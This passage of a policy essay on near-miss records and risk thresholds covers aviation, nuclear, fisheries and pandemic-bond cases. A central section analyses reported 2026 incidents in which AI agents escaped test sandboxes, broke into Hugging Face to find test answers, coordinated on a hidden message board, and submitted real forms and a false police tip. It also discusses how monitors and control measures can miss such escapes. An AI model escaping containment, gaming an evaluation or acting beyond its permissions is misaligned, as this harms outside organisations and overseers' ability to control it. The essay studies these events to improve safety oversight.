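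The airspace layout was a clearer warning. The NTSB calculated that a helicopter flying at the highest permitted altitude on the route could pass as little as 75 feet below a jet landing on one of the runways. With so little room, safety at night depended heavily on the pilots seeing each other. About two thirds of the events in the voluntary safety reports the NTSB reviewed had occurred at night, as the accident did. The helicopter was above its altitude limit when the aircraft collided.

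The NTSB announced its final conclusions in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, with 74 findings and 50 recommendations. It placed much of the blame on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which manages the airspace. In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB criticized the FAA for putting a helicopter route close to a runway approach, not regularly reviewing its routes and the available data, and not acting on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* adds that the FAA had received repeated warnings.

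The route stayed open until the collision, after which the FAA closed the part nearest the airport and restricted other helicopter flights. A trigger could have required a review much earlier. For example, a threshold of ten very close approaches in a year would have been crossed repeatedly, since the average was 26. The right number is debatable, but a false alarm would have taken up little more than the reviewers' time. The NRC's program has a similar advantage, because its lower thresholds call for analysis and don't automatically close a plant.

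### Why near misses mislead

People often take a near miss as proof that they are safe. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), participants judged the manager of a spacecraft project that had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. The manager's decisions were the same in each case, and participants rated the lucky manager much like the successful one. In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars vehicle through bad weather. Those who knew the vehicle had come through similar conditions unharmed were more willing to take the risk.

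Taking reassurance from a near miss isn't always irrational, since each safe outcome is some evidence that the last barrier works. But a near miss is also evidence that the earlier barriers fail. Suppose an airport expects one dangerous approach a year and thinks pilots fail to avoid a collision in one of every 1,000 such approaches, so it estimates 0.001 collisions a year. It then records 26 dangerous approaches in a year, none of which ends in a collision. If the airport gives its earlier estimate of the pilots' failure rate as much weight as about 1,000 cases, the new estimate is only slightly lower, at one in 1,026. If it goes by the latest year, it now expects 26 dangerous approaches a year, so the estimated risk of collision rises about 25 times.

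The significance of near misses depends on whether they are more frequent than expected. An airport that had expected 26 dangerous approaches could reasonably feel slightly reassured. Writing down the expected number beforehand is useful because people who get used to a high number may later think they always expected it.

Changes in reporting can make a record misleading too. If 100 near misses occur and staff report 20 percent of them, managers see 20. If the number then falls to 50 but staff report 60 percent, managers see 30. Safety has improved, but the record makes it look worse. A manager who punishes people for reporting could make safety look better while it gets worse.

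Even the NRC's long record has changed in this way. In the 1970s and 1980s, analysts usually left out faults when a backup still worked, so the NRC thinks its counts for those years are too low. The simple calculations used until 1992 may have exaggerated the danger of some incidents. Analysts have included earthquakes in their assessments of faulty equipment since 2018, and high winds since 2020. The NRC still concludes that safety has improved a great deal, but it doesn't base that conclusion on precursor data alone.

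A more basic problem is that minor incidents and disasters may have different causes. Travers reported that precursors became less frequent between 1984 and 1997 at every level of seriousness except the highest. The most serious occurred about once every two years, too few to reveal a modest decline. They also had no causes or failed systems in common, so preventing more minor incidents might not have prevented them.

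Earlier incidents point to a particular disaster more clearly in some cases than in others. *Lessons Learned Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* contrasts Davis-Besse with the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia. Seal damage and foam strikes on earlier shuttle flights were obvious warnings in hindsight, but the incidents before the discovery at Davis-Besse were less clearly related to it. The close calls near Reagan National resemble the shuttle cases because the same kinds of aircraft had repeatedly flown too near each other in the same place.

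### Learning from one event or none

Organizations can learn from a single event even when they cannot estimate a frequency from it. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) suggests studying such an event in more detail. One accident involves many decisions, and investigators can learn something from each; the NTSB's 74 findings came from one collision. Investigators can also ask people with different interests to explain what happened.

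March and his coauthors also recommend studying what nearly happened and what might have happened. They treat the actual outcome as one draw from many possible histories. If a small change in timing would have turned a near miss into a crash, an organization that looks only at the actual outcome will learn the wrong lesson. An event tree makes these possible histories explicit by listing the ways an incident could have continued and giving each a probability.

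The imagined histories are only as accurate as the knowledge used to build them. According to Travers, about 15 percent of the precursors from 1994 to 1996, and three of the five in 1997, involved events or conditions that the plants' own risk studies had not specifically included. Real incidents can therefore correct an event tree by revealing paths that its designers missed, even when there are too few incidents to estimate a rate.

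AI developers could analyze their own incidents in this way, but they would need to know how often each remaining safeguard fails. The NRC gets many of its failure rates from decades of equipment tests at plants. AI safeguards change with each new model, and several may fail together. A near miss could still show that a safeguard is weaker than the developer assumed. The developer would also need to know whether a less capable model could have caused the same incident before moving a capability threshold on that evidence.

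March and his coauthors warn that people can agree on a false explanation. For years, people at Davis-Besse attributed the deposits to a harmless cause. The NRC now has a second analyst check each potential precursor and gives the plant's owner 30 days to comment on a preliminary finding. The owner may point out errors and supply missing evidence, but the NRC decides how close the incident came to core damage.

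## Near misses at AI developers in 2026

AI developers had near misses in 2026, when models under test acted on outside computers they were not supposed to reach. The most serious, a break-in at the AI hosting company Hugging Face, started an argument about whether OpenAI's highest cyber threshold is set at the right level.

| Incident | What failed | What held | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
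| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | OpenAI's isolation of the test, its handling of earlier alerts, Hugging Face's outer defenses | Hugging Face's detection and containment | Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July; OpenAI linked it to its own models on 20 July |
| Anthropic models enter three organizations' systems, disclosed in July | The internet cut-off for a cyber test | One model stopped when it recognized a real target | Anthropic disclosed it |
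| Anthropic model sends police a false tip, 18 July | Instructions, which did not forbid submitting forms | The police spam filter | Anthropic found it on 28 September |
| OpenAI research model reaches the internet, 20 September | Network isolation | Monitoring and a quick human response | An automatic alert |
| Anthropic model files 20 visa applications, disclosed in October | The practice form | The State Department did not process incomplete forms | Anthropic found it in late September |

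The list is probably incomplete. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after the Hugging Face breach, developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed before.

### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It had switched off the usual safeguards, because a model that refuses to hack gets a misleadingly low score. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models, running as agents that could use tools, escaped their sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers.

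An internal research model did most of this. It was similar in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol, and OpenAI never intended to release it. Agents running on GPT‑5.6 Sol also took part, reproducing one of the attacks and copying private test data into a public dataset.

OpenAI's technical report lists several warnings that the company had. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent reach the internet without permission and take part in an improvised message board. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the cyber test, but they advised that there was no need to stop it. After another alert on 5 July, they found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. Staff took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew of and restarted the tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

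As at Davis-Besse, people saw the signs but did not put them together. OpenAI's incident response leaders did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company learned of the breach only about a week after it happened.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, saw some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets it hosts, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*. Booth (2026) says the immediate consequences were limited but thinks similar behavior in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse (*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*).

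### The other incidents

Anthropic's three breaches also happened during cyber tests. The company had told its models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left them connected, according to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*. Mistaking a real company for part of an exercise is a different error from knowingly leaving the assigned task. Anthropic found it encouraging that one unreleased model stopped after identifying its target as real.

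In October, Anthropic disclosed less serious incidents. A research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but it submitted the real form when the copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that the State Department received 20 incomplete visa applications and processed none of them.

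Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police a tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the police system marked the tip as spam and nobody forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip. The company has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

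The safeguards that worked in these two cases belonged to other organizations, which had built them to stop careless applicants and ordinary spam. They may not stop better models, since a model that completed the visa form correctly would have passed the check that stopped this one.

OpenAI's September incident went better. A research model in training got limited internet access through a network configuration error. Business Today reports that monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

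### Was the Critical threshold too high?

OpenAI had rated GPT‑5.6 Sol High for cybersecurity, which is below Critical. Astra, the model it later designated Critical, was not involved. If models below Critical can break into a real company, the Critical threshold may be too high.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, however, said that the internal model appeared to meet OpenAI's definition of Critical (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). Tyler Johnson, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, agreed, based on a plain reading of the definition. In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, thezvi also agreed. OpenAI's policy at that level was to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

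If these critics are right, the model had crossed the threshold and OpenAI had failed to declare it, so the breach is not evidence that the threshold was too high.

Johnson also saw room for dispute, because the definition requires flaws "of all severity levels" and the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have included the most severe kind. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating. In its first account of the incident, OpenAI (2026) promised to take the matter to its Safety Advisory Group after completing its review, but its 26 August summary gives no rating for the internal model.

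GPT‑5.6 Sol is therefore the only model known to have been below the threshold. Its agents reproduced an attack, but they could read what other agents had posted. This is weaker evidence of danger than if they had found the whole route alone, so the incident does little to show that a High model needs Critical safeguards.

A lower Critical threshold might still have prevented the breach, because the safeguards for Critical models apply during development, while most safeguards for High models apply only at release. But OpenAI could have achieved the same without lowering the threshold, by requiring stronger safeguards for High models from their first internal test.

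A developer finds out whether a model has reached a capability threshold by testing it with its safeguards off. If protections start only after the trigger fires, the test that could make it fire runs without them. The developer therefore has to choose protections for the test based on a forecast of what the model can do or on the previous model's results.

OpenAI has since done something close to this by requiring monitoring of all training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT‑5.6 Sol. OpenAI set this new threshold below Critical, at the level of a model involved in a near miss. The threshold is easy to apply to OpenAI's own models but harder to apply to other developers' models.

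### Was capability the wrong thing to measure?

An experiment that OpenAI ran after the incident provides some of the best evidence about what made the models dangerous. OpenAI tested how often a model tries to compromise the surrounding infrastructure during the hacking exercises. Adding the software and standing instructions that ordinary ChatGPT users get could cut that rate more than a hundredfold. The underlying model was equally capable, so a capability score would not have reflected the difference.

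The effect of a hundredfold cut in the rate of breakout attempts depends on the number of runs. If an agent tries to break out in 5 percent of runs without these measures and 0.05 percent with them, the chance of at least one attempt in 1,000 independent runs falls from near certainty to about 39 percent. The runs in July were not independent. Agents passed on what they found, so one escape could help all the others.

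The tasks also contributed to the incident. The test had 898 exercises, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board during the incident, so an exercise was about 47 times as likely to come up there if no model had ever solved it. Many agents kept attacking Hugging Face after they had the right answer, because they wrongly believed that the scoring also checked how they had found it.

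Training may have encouraged this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that models sometimes received rewards after using unintended methods. But some agents that found the message board judged the attack unethical and refused to join.

Outside experts mostly blamed the containment. Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos told IT Brew that such tests should run on computers with no internet connection. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor, criticized OpenAI for relying on one assessment at the start of the test. He thinks a developer should reassess a long task whenever the model gains new abilities or tools (Ramesh, 2026, *When the sandbox won't hold*).

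Capability still mattered, since the agents could not have escaped without finding previously unknown flaws. Anthropic's incidents show that capability isn't always the main factor. In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, submitted forms because it expected one more confirmation page, a mistake that a more capable model might not have made.

A threshold could account for this by stating the conditions as well as the capability. For example, a developer might allow a model at a given level to use tools only if monitoring is on and the computers cannot reach the internet.

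### Had OpenAI assessed the internal model properly?

Accounts differ on how many models were involved. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* cites a Bloomberg report of three, including one that had not been properly aligned or gone through standard training. OpenAI counts two in its technical report. The article also cites a Reuters report that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that OpenAI did not monitor by default. OpenAI confirms that its monitors of the models' reasoning were not running on these tests.

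OpenAI had also trained the internal model while agents could use the unauthorized message board and internet access. When it reviewed a training run that contributed to the model, it found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings and contacted each other without permission. A developer that looked for such behavior during training would have had a warning before the cyber test began.

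This explanation and the one about containment fit the evidence better than a misplaced Critical threshold does. Both suggest starting assessment and protection earlier, and neither requires OpenAI to change its definition of Critical. OpenAI could learn where that threshold should lie by running its new infrastructure test on older and weaker models in a securely closed environment and recording how far each one gets. This would also help show whether a less capable model could have done the same, which the incident leaves open.

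### Replaying the incident through new monitors

OpenAI later ran its expanded monitoring system on the recorded activity from the incident. According to Business Today's October report, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI had claimed that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

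Thirty hours would be more than enough time to stop the attack. After a alert of the highest severity, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. IT之家 reports that a central control can then stop a model's output within 35 seconds. Together, these steps would have ended the attack about an hour after the escape.

It is unclear which escape the half hour is measured from. OpenAI's technical report dates the agents' first internet access to 8 July and another escape to the night of 9 July. The breach began on 11 July, so a margin of a little over 30 hours fits the later escape better. In that case, the alert would have come a day or more after the first escape.

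A replay tests whether a monitor would notice a particular sequence of events, but not what people would do next. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff received an alert, correctly traced it to the cyber test and let the test continue. A replay also cannot show how the agents would have reacted to being stopped. If their route had been blocked after an hour, they might have given up, or looked for another way out that the monitor was less likely to catch.

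The monitor's designers also knew what they were looking for. OpenAI wrote in August that, for its review of past activity, it had used hindsight from the investigation to make its monitor better at catching the kinds of behavior in this incident. That is a sensible way to improve a monitor, but it makes the incident a poor test, because a monitor adjusted until it catches a known event will catch that event however bad it is at catching others.

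Even with an untouched monitor, a single success would show little. At 95 percent confidence, catching one event out of one rules out only detection rates below 5 percent, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. Catching 20 out of 20 would rule out rates below about 86 percent.

OpenAI could get those 20 cases without waiting for accidents, because it already has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, get past security boundaries and contact agents they should be isolated from. If the people who tune the monitor have not seen these attempts, the share it catches is a fair estimate of how often it would catch others of that kind. A developer with several real incidents could also tune the monitor on all but one of them and test it on the one left out, as the influenza researchers did.

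The September escape is better evidence than the replay, because it was a new event and the monitor caught it live. But it is only one event, and escapes the monitor missed may not be on record.

A fair test would also need harmless activity, since a monitor that flagged everything would pass any replay. If a developer makes 10,000 runs a day and the monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of them, staff get 100 false alerts a day, which take 50 hours to check at 30 minutes each. To limit this, OpenAI runs a detector that needs little computing power on all of a model's output and passes only suspicious cases to slower detectors that need more.

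*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, agrees that reasonable monitoring would have caught the incident, but raises the concern that OpenAI confuses treating the symptoms of misalignment with reducing it. Calibration has to keep the two separate, because better monitoring lowers the chance that an escape leads to harm but may leave the model just as likely to attempt one.

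### Whether reporting rules would build a record

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is meant to give policymakers more evidence about AI risks, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues. But state officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the law's threshold for mandatory reporting. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites this as a sign that the rules need to change.

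A record of only serious harm would have the same gap as the record of capability triggers, because it would leave out most cases where some barriers failed and others held. American nuclear regulators avoid this gap by also collecting reports of lesser faults.

OpenAI did notify the authorities in Europe. But GovAI notes that EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share lessons with each other. The rules may not cover the internal model that did most of the work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

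New York's RAISE Act, passed in 2026, created an agency to monitor incidents. Matias and Zhang point out that the law selects which models to cover by the money and computing power spent on training them, which are poor indicators of what an agent can do with its tools. They also note that the law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and that there are no agreed standards for what a report should contain.

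GovAI recommends that governments require reports of near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use, and require independent investigations of the most serious ones. It also recommends rules on which data developers must keep, and trials of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, carried out with Redwood Research, shows the need for independence. METR (2026) took no payment from OpenAI, although it used free model access worth roughly $400,000. But OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the team's observations in late May and most of the agents' later break-in at OpenAI.

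In October, after Anthropic's disclosures, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and appointed an official to lead the design of a reporting process. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes voluntary guidance that three federal agencies published the day after the appointment. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's controls, even if no outsider is affected. A control near miss is an event that stopped short of this but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

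These definitions would cover much more than California's rule did, but they exclude cases where an attacker's instructions are the main cause. Tricking a model into helping with a weapon would therefore not count as a control incident. Thresholds for biological weapons are mainly about that kind of misuse, so they would need a separate record of it.

Hoefer also warns that candid reports could help plaintiffs and prosecutors show what a company knew and when. Fear of lawsuits could therefore reduce reporting without improving safety. Slow discovery of incidents also distorts the count. With delays like the 72 days in the Philadelphia case, the most recent two months will always look safer than they were.

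### What each report would need

A report can help set a threshold only if it includes more than an account of what happened. The last column of this table shows how much of the necessary information OpenAI's August summary gives for Hugging Face.

| Information | Use in calibration | In OpenAI's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Capability level of each model, measured the same way across companies | Shows whether incidents become more common or more serious as capability rises | Internal model compared with GPT‑5.6 Sol in scale, but no rating |
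| Exposure, such as the number of runs with the same tools and safeguards | Turns a count of incidents into a rate | Number of exercises, but not of runs |
| Barriers that failed or held | Shows how much protection was left | Described in detail |
| Chance that the incident would have escalated to severe harm | Lets analysts weigh minor and major incidents together | No estimate |

It is easy to overlook how many runs produced a set of incidents. Suppose a developer's older model escapes twice in 10,000 runs and its newer model escapes six times in 100,000. The newer model has three times as many incidents but less than a third of the rate. Someone who saw only the incident reports would conclude that the danger had grown and might lower the threshold for the wrong reason.

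The chance of escalation would be the hardest item to estimate. An analyst could build an event tree for the Hugging Face incident, as nuclear engineers do for reactors, starting with the agents already inside the company's servers. The tree would then branch on whether Hugging Face noticed the agents in time and whether they went on to do something more harmful than look for test answers. Detection depends on Hugging Face's defenses in one week of July, and what the agents did next depends on the task OpenAI had set. An estimate for these agents might therefore be far too low for equally capable ones with a different goal.

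## Testing decision rules by simulation in fisheries and pandemic finance

Like AI developers, fisheries managers often have to choose a rule before they have any record of how it performs. It may take decades to learn whether a new rule for setting catches works, and a bad one can ruin the fish stock. Scientists therefore first test the complete rule, including the data collection and the response, in many simulated fisheries. They call this method management strategy evaluation.

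Researchers know the true state of each simulated world, or operating model, so they can count misses and false alarms directly. They can also simulate the same stock with and without a fishing ban, whereas after a real ban they can't observe what would have happened without it. The results are useful only if the simulated stocks behave enough like real ones.

### How management strategy evaluation works

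Managers and other interested groups first agree on what the rule should achieve, as Punt, Butterworth and colleagues explain in *Management strategy evaluation*. A goal such as avoiding overfishing is too vague to test, so they express it in numbers. For example, they might require that the stock have less than a 5 percent chance of falling below 20 percent of its unfished size in any year. They also choose measures of the catch, usually its average size and how much it varies from year to year.

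Fisheries scientists define risk either as the chance that a stock is below its limit in a given year or as the chance that it falls below the limit at least once over a longer period. The choice matters a good deal. Suppose a stock has a 2 percent chance of being below the limit in each year, independently of other years. It meets the 5 percent standard every year, but has a 33 percent chance of falling below the limit at least once in 20 years.

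Scientists then build several operating models, fitting them to real data where they can. The models differ on whatever is uncertain about the fishery, such as how fast the stock grows, whether it is one stock or two, how accurate the surveys are, and whether fishers keep to their quotas.

Next, the computer simulates a year of management. Suppose the true stock is 50,000 tonnes, but the simulated survey puts it at 60,000. The rule allows a catch of 10 percent of the survey estimate, so the quota is 6,000 tonnes. The simulated fishers exceed it and take 6,600, which is 13.2 percent of the true stock. If breeding and growth add 5,000 tonnes, next year's stock is 48,400 tonnes. The computer then generates a new survey and applies the rule again. After several simulated decades, it starts over with different random errors, and it repeats the exercise for every rule in every operating model.

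This feedback distinguishes the method from a simple forecast. A forecast that holds the quota fixed for 20 years overstates the risk, because real managers would cut the quota as the surveys got worse. Simulating the feedback can also reveal that a rule responds too slowly, even if its threshold is sensible.

The simulation tests every rule with the same series of random numbers, so that no rule looks good merely because its simulated years were better. Punt and colleagues also recommend testing the rules with perfect data. A rule that fails when managers know exactly how many fish there are will almost certainly fail when they rely on real surveys.

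Testing the rule exactly as managers would apply it can be slow, because the computer may have to repeat a full statistical assessment of the stock in every simulated period. For one Alaskan pollock fishery, 100 runs of 45 years took a fast computer more than three weeks. Researchers often skip the assessment and instead add random error to the simulated stock's true size. When the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea compared this shortcut with the full method, a different rule performed best under each. Only four of the 18 evaluations that the council later reviewed had tested the actual assessment.

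Simulation can also show the benefit of better measurement. In an early study of South African anchovy, more precise surveys allowed larger catches at the same risk of collapse.

Researchers are advised to divide their trials into a reference set and a robustness set. The reference set contains the most plausible operating models, and managers mainly use it to choose between rules. The robustness set tests whether the preferred rule fails in unlikely but possible situations, such as a sudden mass die-off. A rule that allows slightly smaller catches than other rules in the reference set might still be the better choice if it is the only one that protects the stock after a die-off.

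Punt and colleagues know of no fishery where managers chose the rule by combining all the measures into a single score. Managers want to see how much catch they would give up for a safer stock, and that choice is up to them rather than the scientists.

### Six rules for dusky rockfish

*Testing Management Procedures via Closed Loop Simulations (Dusky Rockfish)*, a NOAA Fisheries tutorial for the US agency's modeling software, compares six rules for managing dusky rockfish in the Gulf of Alaska, including the rule that managers there use by default.

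The default rule depends on *B*, the weight of spawning fish as a percentage of what it would be without fishing. The full fishing rate, *F*₄₀, is the one that leaves spawning per recruit, the measure biologists use to compare stocks, at 40 percent of its unfished level. In the tutorial's program, the permitted fishing rate is

- *F*₄₀, if *B* is at least 40
- *F*₄₀ × (*B*/40 − 0.05) / 0.95, if *B* is between 2 and 40
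- zero, if *B* is 2 or less

The tutorial's text describes a ban on fishing below 5 percent of unfished biomass, but its program sets the threshold at 5 percent of the target biomass. Because the target is 40 percent of unfished biomass, the program's ban starts at 2 percent. For a stock at 4 percent, the rule in the text would ban fishing, while the program would allow it at about 5 percent of the full rate. Such a discrepancy could easily go unnoticed while a stock is healthy, which is a good reason to test the same program that managers will use.

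Another rule starts reducing the fishing rate at 60 percent instead of 40, and a third never reduces it. The next table shows the fishing rate each rule allows, as a percentage of the full rate.

| Spawning biomass, % of unfished | Default rule | Reduction from 60% | Constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 40 | 100 | 65 | 100 |
| 20 | 47 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 21 | 12 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

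Two more rules are the default rule and the rule that starts at 60 percent, each with a catch cap of 3,000 tonnes a year, roughly the historical average. The sixth rule allows no fishing and serves as a baseline.

The software simulated each rule 200 times in each of two scenarios, with each run covering 50 years. In one scenario, the number of young fish joining the stock varied as it had in the past. In the other, it collapsed for about two decades and then rebounded strongly. The simulated managers assessed the stock every two years from imperfect data.

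With past variation, the uncapped rules gave larger catches, while the capped rules left more fish in the sea and had the steadiest catches. The rules differed more in the collapse. Starting the reduction at 60 percent cut catches early and preserved more of the stock, but made catches more variable. The constant rate allowed larger catches during the collapse and smaller ones after the recovery. NOAA Fisheries concluded that the two capped rules offered a good balance overall.

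Those two rules have different thresholds but the same cap on catches in good years, so the cap may have mattered more here than the threshold. Studying the threshold alone would not show this. But two scenarios are too few for a real decision, and the tutorial presents them only as a demonstration.

### The whaling procedure

Whaling is the closest precedent for testing a rule that has no record. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, the intergovernmental body that regulates whaling, adopted a moratorium on commercial catches. According to Hammond and Donovan, it did so partly because existing methods could not produce safe catch limits. The Commission's Scientific Committee then spent more than eight years developing the Revised Management Procedure, which the Commission adopted in 1994. Butterworth, who coauthored the guide to good practice, credits the Commission with pioneering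 the use of simulation to test decision rules.

The procedure centers on the Catch Limit Algorithm, which calculates a quota from past catches and estimates of whale numbers. It sets the quota at zero when it estimates that a stock is below 54 percent of its natural size. Five groups of scientists had proposed rival procedures, and the Committee compared them in simulations before recommending one.

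*Variants of CLA* describes simulated whale populations with a realistic mix of ages and sexes, each managed for 100 years. The trials varied how the population grew and how wrong the catch records and surveys were. The Committee tuned the algorithm on one base case, adjusting its settings until the simulated stock ended the century at a chosen share of its natural size. The other trials tested whether the tuned algorithm still protected the whales when its assumptions were wrong.

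The tuning target is a policy choice. Norway uses the algorithm to manage its minke whaling, and *Simulation trials for a re-tuned Catch Limit Algorithm* (Aldrin, Huseby and Schweder, 2006) tested a version with different tuning. Japan has used a target of 60 percent. A higher target leaves more whales but allows smaller catches. Simulation can show the size of that trade-off, but not whether more whales or larger catches are preferable.

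In the trials, the selected procedure was robust to a wide range of errors, but later researchers found gaps in the tests. In *A note on tuning the Catch Limit Algorithm for commercial baleen whaling* (2008), Aldrin, Huseby and Schweder reported that stocks approach their final level so slowly that simulated trials should cover 300 years. A stock that looks satisfactory after a century may still be changing.

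Most of the original trials also assumed either a single population or two populations with no continuing movement between them. According to Martien, Gregovich and Punt's *Defining the appropriate ‘Unit-To-Conserve’ under the International Whaling Commission’s Revised Management Procedure*, none covered a range of movement rates. This matters because a quota that is safe for one large population could wipe out a small local one if whalers took all their catch there.

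The Committee has since adopted rules that make it harder to favor convenient scenarios. Its members rate the plausibility of each assumption as high, medium or low, and default to medium if they cannot agree. A trial gets the rating of its least plausible assumption. The Committee specifies in advance how well a procedure must protect the whales in trials rated high and in those rated medium, and ignores trials rated low. Ignoring them keeps far-fetched scenarios from deciding the outcome, but would be harder to defend where the main concern is an unlikely catastrophe.

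The Commission does use a simulation-tested rule for Indigenous hunting of bowhead whales off Alaska and Russia. Several teams competed to design it, and the version adopted in 2003 averages the results of the two best entries. In 2007 the Committee considered whether the bowheads might be two stocks. New trials showed that having two stocks would make little difference to how the rule performed, so the Commission kept it.

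The International Whaling Commission has never used its procedure for setting commercial whaling quotas. According to its *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (2000), the Commission still wanted an inspection scheme, arrangements to keep total catches within the limits, and a formal entry in its regulations before it would use the procedure. Japan resumed commercial whaling in its own waters in 2019, outside the Commission, and the Fisheries Agency of Japan set quotas for sei and Bryde's whales in line with the procedure.

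A government can accept that a quota is safe and still object to whaling, or doubt that whalers will respect the limit. The simulations tested only whether the calculated quotas were safe, so even excellent results could not settle those disagreements.

### Southern bluefin tuna

The managers of southern bluefin tuna have used a tested decision rule. For almost a decade, the countries fishing for it had struggled to agree on a total catch because the state of the stock was so uncertain. In 2002 they began developing a rule that would adjust the catch as new data arrived (Kurota, Hiramatsu and colleagues, 2010, *Developing a management procedure robust to uncertainty for southern bluefin tuna*).

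The scientists' early trials did not include the possibility that past catches had been larger than the records showed. Such an error affects the whole simulation, because scientists estimate a stock's size and growth partly from how it responded to past fishing. If the stock had withstood heavier catches than were recorded, it may have been larger or more productive than the operating models assumed.

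In 2011 the managers adopted a rule meant to give the stock a 70 percent chance of recovering to 20 percent of its unfished size by 2035. Under the plan that Punt and colleagues describe, the managers would normally change the total catch only every three years and would fully review the rule every nine.

The managers' scientists estimated the stock at about 5 percent of its unfished size in 2011 and about 20 percent in 2020, so it reached the target about 15 years early. In 2019 the managers adopted a new rule with a target of 30 percent.

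The early recovery is encouraging, but it involves only one stock under one rule, and it doesn't show that the simulations were accurate. They may have been too pessimistic, or the tuna may have had several unusually good breeding years.

### Exceptional circumstances

Punt and colleagues think a tested rule probably can't be left to run unattended for many years, as some scientists once believed. They cite, among other reasons, the tuna catches that the early trials missed. They recommend regular reviews and an "exceptional circumstances" clause, which lets managers suspend or override the rule when new data fall outside the simulated range. The rules for southern bluefin tuna and several South African stocks have such clauses, but most tested rules do not.

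Suppose 95 percent of the simulated surveys for a given year lie between 60 and 140, and the real survey result is 45. Under the clause, managers must stop relying on the rule until scientists have found out why the result fell outside that range. Something the operating models left out may have harmed the stock, or the survey may have gone wrong.

An exceptional circumstances clause is itself a trigger, and someone has to choose its threshold. With a 95 percent range, the clause has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each year even if the simulations are perfect. Over ten independent years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40 percent. A wider range would reduce that chance, but the clause would take longer to detect a real change. If managers don't set the range in advance, they may be tempted to find exceptional circumstances whenever they dislike a quota.

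Such a clause can be triggered only by changes that appear in the data. If catch records are wrong in a way that fits the simulations, the data will not look exceptional.

The Pacific sardine rule shows how a tested rule can go out of date. From 1998, the share of the stock that American fishers could take ranged from 5 to 15 percent, depending on the sea temperature at a pier in La Jolla, California. Scientists later found that temperatures at the pier no longer followed the same trends as most other measurements offshore. The rule had no exceptional circumstances clause, and managers revised it in 2014.

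The whaling procedure deals with missing data more strictly. If no new survey arrives within a set period, the quota falls to zero. This gives anyone who wants to keep hunting a reason to pay for surveys, and it prevents managers from avoiding an inconvenient new estimate by continuing to use an old one.

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

In 2017 the World Bank used simulated outbreaks in designing a trigger for emergency payments. It had set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility after the 2014 West African Ebola epidemic to get money to poor countries faster. Bonds worth $320 million provided part of the money. Investors received interest but would lose some or all of their capital if an outbreak met stated conditions. The disaster-modeling company AIR Worldwide analyzed the risk and later checked whether outbreaks met the conditions, according to *IBRD CAR 111-112* on the trade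 website Artemis.

Designers of pandemic finance triggers start by checking which past outbreaks would have set off a draft version. Serious outbreaks are rare, so the designers also test the draft on a large catalogue of simulated ones, then revise the terms and test again. Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan (2025) describe this process in *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response*.

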